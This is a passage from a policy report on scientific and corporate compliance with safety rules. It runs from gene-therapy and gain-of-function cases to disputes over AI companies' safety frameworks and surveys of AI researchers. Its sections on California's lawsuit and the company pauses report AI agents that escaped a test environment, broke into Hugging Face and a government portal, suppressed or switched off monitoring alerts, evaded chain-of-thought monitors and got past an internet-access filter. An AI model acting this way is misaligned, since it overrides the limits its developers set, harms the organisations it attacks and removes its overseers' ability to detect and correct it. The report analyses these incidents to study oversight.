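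Martin Cline, who chaired a department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), evaded his board in 1980. He had asked it in May 1979 to let him treat inherited blood disorders by putting new genes into patients' bone marrow cells. UCLA also had a biosafety committee for recombinant DNA, and each committee initially deferred to the other. Cline then proposed to cut the DNA into fragments before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and he could avoid the biosafety committee. This creative compliance arguably made the treatment more dangerous for patients and less likely to work.

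Cline also resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The board let him reject direct competitors as reviewers. All four experts the board consulted still judged the experiment premature.

In July 1980, while the board was considering his proposal, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after telling both patients that he would not. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy. When an NIH ethicist phoned him about rumours of the experiment, he denied it. The *Los Angeles Times* first reported the experiment that October.

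Cline resigned as department chair, and NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for NIH funding. DAB (1982), a federal decision on an appeal by UCLA's medical school, put the funding withheld in that case at $162,283. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the heavier penalty, and a fitting one for someone who may have been seeking fame.

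Cline deceived his patients and collaborators as well as his board, which a grievance against UCLA would not explain, and he had a say in who reviewed him. Still, the review process could be partly to blame. According to Tyler's theory of procedural fairness, treatment like the fourteen months of delay and the two committees with overlapping duties makes people less willing to follow rules. A researcher who thinks a board is obstructing him for no good reason may start telling it only what will get his study approved.

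Cline's case is also only one example. Surveys could cover many more researchers, but as with Tyler and Blader's surveys of employees, it would be hard to separate cause from effect. Intense competition, for instance, could make researchers feel unfairly treated and also tempt them to cheat.

After Cline, NIH's recombinant DNA committee began reviewing gene therapy experiments nationally. It published more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer, and by the end of 1996 it had considered 149 proposals. LeRoy Walters, the ethicist who led this work, thought its success might have depended on features such as open meetings, frequent revision of the questions, and reviewers who knew the field but weren't direct competitors. Cook-Deegan adds that a university board struggles to refuse a prominent local researcher who brings in money and prestige, while a national committee has less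 to lose. A committee inside an AI company probably has the same difficulty as the university board when it reviews the company's most important model.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Biologists have never reached similar agreement about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers studying the virus voluntarily paused their work but, unlike the molecular biologists, didn't reach a common view.

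Supporters say such experiments help them predict how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, one of the critics, challenges supporters to name a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the most dangerous experiments have helped to produce. He complains in *Headwinds and harm* (2026) that resistance from researchers has been the one constant in the dispute.

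The American government tightened its rules on risky pathogen studies in 2024, although the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes them as narrower than those proposed the year before. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

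The policy finally came in July 2026, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as its starting date. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

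- it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one;
- it could have significant negative consequences for society.

Research that could potentially meet this definition may receive money only after an independent panel has reviewed it.

Lead scientists must decide whether their own proposals fall into either group and confirm the decision in writing. The panel may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Scientists can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they deliberately give a false answer, or if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly.

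This arrangement depends heavily on what scientists believe. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". A virologist who thinks the hazard is exaggerated could honestly say that an experiment lacks this potential, while a more worried colleague would send the same experiment to the panel. If an auditor disagreed with the virologist, that would be a difference of scientific opinion, which is much harder to punish than a lie. AI developers who set their own danger thresholds have similar room for judgement.

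Even supporters of tighter control have doubts about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight but warned that stopping some of the listed research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), by contrast, praises the policy for putting responsibility on lead scientists, who know their own work best.

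Like the earlier ban on embryo research, this one does not stop the work everywhere, and the policy acknowledges that doing so would need further legislation. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must tell their main federal funder about any such work that others pay for. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that ignoring this may affect their chances of federal funding later. It also exempts purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

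NIH plans to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules that would cover biohazards in general while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. They would apply to privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH is taking comments until October 19, 2026, and has asked how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund.

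### What carries over to AI

NIH could suspend Thomas's grants because it was paying for his research. The largest AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a threat to withdraw government research grants would mainly affect university laboratories. In this respect, these developers are more like private fertility clinics than like molecular biologists in 1976. Governments also buy AI services and could attach safety conditions to their contracts, but a company could decline a contract if it found the conditions too burdensome.

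Commercial competition already put pressure on biologists in the 1970s. Groups at UCSF, Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were racing to clone the insulin gene. Genentech, a start-up with no income, was the first to synthesise and patent human insulin, according to *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), and earned royalties from the drug company Eli Lilly. Laboratories worked round the clock as they neared a result, while the NIH committee met once a quarter. Even so, few breaches of the rules are known. William Rutter, who ran the UCSF laboratory, testified that his scientists had delayed some research while waiting for NIH to clear a better plasmid.

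AI companies compete for far larger sums than the gene cloners did, and a delay of a few months can lose them customers as well as scientific credit, so they may find it harder to wait for a slow committee. The UCSF case suggests that regulators could at least prevent careless breaches by giving clear decisions quickly and in writing.

Experiments also reassured biologists within a few years, and NIH could relax its guidelines before researchers ran out of patience. AI developers may not get the same relief, because they keep replacing their models with more capable ones, whereas a plasmid stays the same after it passes a safety test. A good result for one model is weak evidence about what the next can do. If rules on AI have to stay strict or become stricter, biologists' obedience in the 1970s is a poor guide to how long AI researchers would put up with them.

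Asilomar is a reason to let working scientists help write the rules. Engineers might find rules more reasonable if respected researchers from several companies drafted them together than if their own company's policy team did. The danger is that those researchers would also want to loosen the rules. Berg's colleagues did, and they were fortunate that the hazard proved small.

The people at Asilomar also broadly agreed that the risk deserved attention. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is even plausible, which puts them closer to today's virologists. AI researchers at a meeting could still agree on visible precautions, which even a sceptic like Thomas followed, but they would find it much harder to agree on when a model is dangerous enough to hold back.

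## Are AI companies keeping to the letter of the rules and missing their purpose?

California lets each large developer decide when a model is dangerous enough to hold back, and then requires the developer to follow the standard it set. The most detailed accusations so far of breaching this duty concern OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Most come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies. It accuses OpenAI of breaking the letter of its own commitments, which would be a more basic failure than following the letter but missing the purpose. OpenAI says it has complied with the law.

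### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after California's law took effect. In its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to rate how dangerous its models' abilities are, OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High in any risk area before putting safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time and said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

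The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the allegedly missing ones as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it called its own wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already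 led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

The British companies that McBarnet studied had to find gaps in rules that Parliament had written. OpenAI wrote this rule itself, and explained what it meant in the same report that announced the release. People who write rules do sometimes word them badly and then clarify them honestly. Internal messages could help to show whether that happened here. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if staff had already read the rule in the narrower way before they knew how the model would score.

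In OpenAI's favour, it rated the model High while saying that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that threshold. A company determined to avoid the safeguards could have rated the model lower, and outsiders would have found that harder to challenge.

The Midas Project sees a wider pattern, claiming in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. But its tracker records policy changes and violations, so a release that a company quietly postponed to keep a promise would probably never appear there. The tracker therefore can't show how often commitments hold.

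### One framework for the law and another for releases

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under California's law. It is also the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework when it released models.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
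|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Defines OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties |
| **Models covered** | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU |
| **Main risk areas** | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
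| **Ratings** | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for harmful manipulation, which has no defined tiers |

When OpenAI announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applied relevant parts of the framework to particular regulations. Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping both. California and the EU define the risks in their own ways, and a company may want its internal policy to go further than either requires.

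In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI was not following the legal document. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to assess each new model in all four risk areas and give it a tier in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three safety reports mentioned the tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and pointed to its safety reports and its ratings under the Preparedness Framework.

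The allegation is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI says in the legal document that it will estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has not defined any tiers for manipulation, so it had no rating to publish. For cyber offence, it rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical in nearly the same way as the legal document defines Tier 3, so a reader who knew both documents could work out the missing rating.

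No such substitute existed for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this risk. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend partly on whether a model can deceive its overseers. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations where someone strongly prompts it to. A Tier 2 model can reliably escape detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

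*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that models of Astra's class could evade OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The instructions to evade suggest Tier 1, but the fact that evasion succeeded suggests Tier 2. OpenAI gave readers relevant and rather worrying evidence, but not its judgement of how serious it was.

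If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI fulfilled part of the rule's purpose but didn't do what its text required. The missing tiers also look like a mild case of decoupling, in which release teams worked from one document while the company showed regulators another. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. In that case, it might have followed its assessment process, and the dispute would be about whether its public reports were complete.

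Haste is another explanation. The June preview came out about a month after the new framework, and the staff who wrote its safety report may have been using an old template. That explanation is less plausible for Astra in September, and would be even less so for any model released after the Midas Project published its complaint.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta says OpenAI told his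 office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, it alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that the unsafe testing was a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed the testing's social value. No court has ruled on either claim.

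News accounts of the complaint describe no claim under SB 53. The state might still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" practices. One possible reason for using older laws is that SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developer. An attack that steals data but hurts nobody could therefore not have to be reported, even though lawmakers presumably wanted this kind of warning.

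In his broadest accusation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and ...". He said the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

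Neither his more specific allegations nor the public facts establish a motive. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had been escaping before July. Managers who ignored such signs would have put speed ahead of safety, but if they missed them, they may have cared a great deal about safety and had poor monitoring.

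OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying when agents act against instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories' troubles may show that the problem is technically hard, but not that OpenAI took reasonable care, since the whole industry could be careless at once.

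The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI appears to have met the letter of a legal demand but not its purpose. OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), the company says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

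Bonta drew some of his evidence from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI had promised in September to disclose such behaviour "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. If disclosures lead mainly to lawsuits, companies may stop volunteering information, like the resentful managers Bardach and Kagan described. But Reuters also notes that AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

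The penalties the state is requesting are small for a company of OpenAI's size. At $2,500 for each violation, 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000, though a court might count far more than 80. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over internal records. Those records would be much better evidence about the company's culture than anything public so far, but the two sides could settle before a trial reveals them.

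### Plans that companies may rewrite

A developer that finds its own framework too strict can change it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026 in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

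Anthropic argued in the new policy that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI had taken a similar position in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

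The argument is reasonable for a single company. A manager can accept the purpose of a safety rule and still doubt that she should bear the whole burden while competitors carry on. Lenox found this free-riding problem in the chemical industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, as one would expect if the company meant what it said in February.

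If every company adopted the same policy, though, at most one would have to consider pausing at any time, because only one developer can have a significant lead. In a close race, which could be the most dangerous period, none would have to.

SB 53 lets a developer make revisions like this one, even if they remove its most important safeguard, as long as it publishes and explains them. But if developers had to keep every promise forever, they would promise very little. A public revision also gives critics something to argue with, which they would not have if the company kept the old promise on paper and planned to ignore it. The law's weakness is that the developer's reasons don't have to convince anyone outside the company.

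### Who signed the European code

A company's signature on the EU's Code of Practice is weak evidence that it agrees with the Code. Google signed the whole Code but warned that it could slow Europe's development of AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised other parts as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

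Signing gives a company a simpler way to show regulators that it complies with the act, so it has good reason to sign regardless of what its managers think about catastrophic risk. Refusing is equally hard to interpret, because Meta's objections might be a cover for not wanting safety duties, or its lawyers might sincerely dislike the drafting. Either way, outsiders cannot tell from the refusal how carefully Meta tests its models.

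The Code's effect on signatories is also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's legal framework is only a summary of the document the Code requires. European officials may be able to tell whether the full version affects decisions, but the public mostly can't.

### Compliance statements on Hugging Face

The AI Act affects many smaller developers who share their work on Hugging Face, as well as frontier companies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched about 4.2 million of the platform's repository cards, the pages where people describe the models, datasets and applications they upload. The search covered repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

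Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the act in a relevant way. Two researchers sorted these by hand and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. They found that 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared that their model complied, while others wrote that users in the EU were responsible for following the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that these statements are more about who is responsible than about how anyone complies, so a reader can't easily check whether the owner has done anything.

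Nine cards claimed that the act or part of it did not apply. One owner reasoned that the model fell below the act's threshold of 10^23 computing operations, but that figure comes from non-binding guidance by the Commission. This looks more like confusion than creative compliance, because someone who had studied the law to avoid it would probably have known where the threshold came from.

The rarity of these statements is weak evidence of disregard. Most uploads are probably not general-purpose models, and the act exempts many free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties. A developer can also document a model properly without naming the act, or handle compliance privately. The researchers say the low number does not mean developers are failing to comply, and suggest that a lack of awareness or of templates could explain it.

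The act did influence some decisions. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said it had retired them partly to prepare for the act's requirements. The models were old by then, so the company may have given up little by retiring them.

Other users did little to police these claims. The researchers found only 15 discussions that alleged violations of the act, and one person had started ten of them. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three of the ten, and owners hid two.

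### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Regulators and researchers have had more time to examine an older rule, Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

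impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But under Local Law 144, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool unchanged, though it may still be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

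Employers can also decide that the law doesn't cover them, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool because a recruiter had the final say. The researchers coined the phrase "null compliance" for cases like this, where outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption.

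Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had a strong reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

Better enforcement could have answered some of these questions. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law. An applicant who does not know that an algorithm rejected her is unlikely to complain. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies they reviewed. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

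The law is only a partial guide to frontier AI, because it concerns discrimination and most of the employers it covers did not build the tools they use. Even so, much of its failure came from unclear scope and weak checking. A regulator could not tell from the empty web pages whether employers rejected the law's purpose or had never heard of it.

### When companies held back

AI companies have also taken steps that cost them money and that no statute clearly required. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its article *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments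 for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company ended that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

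These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that safety work at these companies is only for show. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which managers shelved because it did badly on a test. At the invented company at the start of this report, no test result could have stopped a release.

Conviction is still only one explanation for the pauses. Most of them followed embarrassing incidents, and by September investigators were looking into OpenAI, so a cautious lawyer with no interest in catastrophic risk might have recommended pausing. The companies also had a commercial reason to pause, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and breaks into other people's systems.

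Under its own framework, OpenAI may have had little choice about part of the August pause. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to meet the definition of Critical for cybersecurity. Calvin noted that at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have specific safeguards before it continues development. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. If the framework prompted this pause, OpenAI's own rule restrained it even when pausing was expensive.

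The September incident also shows that good intentions are not enough. OpenAI had tightened its controls during the summer, but an agent still got out. Whatever its managers believed, they did not yet know how to contain their models reliably.

### What conduct can reveal about motive

An act is evidence of conviction only if people with conviction are more likely to do it than people without. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

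odds of conviction afterwards = odds beforehand × P(act if convinced) / P(act if not convinced)

The table starts from even odds, meaning a 50% chance that the people in charge accept the rule's purpose. The other figures are invented.

| Act | Chance if convinced | Chance if not convinced | Chance of conviction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a required report on time | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Pauses training after a public scandal | 80% | 50% | 62% |
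| Delays a model over a danger that outsiders don't know about and no rule covers | 40% | 5% | 89% |

A private, expensive delay is by far the best evidence of the three. Outsiders rarely hear about such delays, though, and a company that announces one gets some publicity from it, which makes its motive doubtful again.

The same reasoning applies to failures. Tiers could be missing because managers regard the legal framework as a formality, or because nobody told the staff writing the safety report that a new framework existed. Repeating the omission after a warning is better evidence of the first explanation than the original omission was, because the company can no longer plead ignorance. It does less to rule out a lack of capacity. OpenAI may not know how to place a model in a loss-of-control tier that OpenAI itself calls exploratory, but an honest company in that position could say so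 and publish its best estimate.

A company may also have no single motive. At OpenAI, the lawyers who wrote the legal framework, the engineers who tested Astra and the executives who shelved its successor could all have had different reasons. An engineer's request for another week of testing, together with her manager's answer, would be better evidence of conviction than either framework.

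## What do AI researchers and engineers think of safety rules, and why?

Private conversations between engineers and managers rarely become public, so most evidence about AI researchers' beliefs comes from surveys. These mainly measure how dangerous researchers think AI is. Few cover whether researchers think the law should address the danger, which is a separate question because a researcher can fear AI and still think a particular rule is useless.

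### What the surveys found

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

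In the best-known question, respondents estimate how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question covers more than extinction, so some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

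Nobody knows what the 90% who didn't reply think, and worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's dangers. If only 30% of nonrespondents would have put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32% instead of 51%.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Such a check can compare facts available for everyone invited, such as where they work, but not their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 results. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they have misunderstood it.

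Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower development each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who put the risk at 10% or more did not choose a slower pace. Some of them may expect faster progress to cure diseases or help solve the safety problem.

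Seventy-two percent wanted more research on AI safety. That is much easier to support than a law, because more research funding has no downside for most researchers and may even pay their salaries.

Respondents to the survey also rated how concerning various scenarios were over the next 30 years. The share with substantial or extreme concern was 83% for AI making false information easier to spread, about 70% for dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. California's SB 53 covers both weapons and loss of control, and these answers suggest that researchers would more readily see the point of its duties on weapons than of those on loss of control.

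An open question can give a very different impression. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the one Cian O'Donovan led in 2025, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts findings, because someone may think there is a 10% chance of disaster this century and still worry more about fake videos at the next election.

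In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both are probably describing the same survey, in which case more than a tenth wanted to stop altogether. Almost half of the 103 still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

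The Cybernews survey came after a summer of incidents and resignations, so opinion may have shifted since 2024. But even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. The two surveys also asked different questions of different people.

### From worry to support for rules

Specialists in AI risk do want somebody to act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. In late 2025, 272 experts from various countries rated 24 risks. The experts thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They assigned the most responsibility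 for preventing this to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

An expert can say that governments are responsible without supporting a particular law. For example, they could give regulators a high score for responsibility but think every bill so far has been badly written.

Experts also largely agree on what developers should do. In a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. But only 51 experts responded, and the questions were about what laboratories should do, not what the law should require. A researcher who approves of a test designed by her own team may still object if a government office demands it.

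In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined why 111 AI experts disagree about the danger of AI. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

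But many of these experts knew little about the arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek the same useful things, such as more resources or protection from being switched off. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

One explanation is that people dismiss the danger because they haven't come across the case for it. Another is that people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. A survey taken once can't separate these explanations, so Field's result doesn't show that teaching the arguments would change anybody's mind.

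### Researchers at the leading companies

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because these companies have been publishing less in the conferences and journals it draws on. Its survey is therefore least informative about the people whom SB 53 and the European Code of Practice affect most.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, supported his concern and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, which implies that he thinks rules could help.

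Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with 22 people and has released 12 of them, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes how people who share a worry about human extinction act on it differently. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more but stays there because he believes his work reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her, since a laboratory pays her salary.

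Palisade says its sample is not representative. It recruited people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. An engineer who works on making a model answer faster and rarely thinks about extinction had little reason to take part. Such engineers probably outnumber safety researchers by a wide margin, and there is no good survey of what they think.

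### The dispute over SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused such a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

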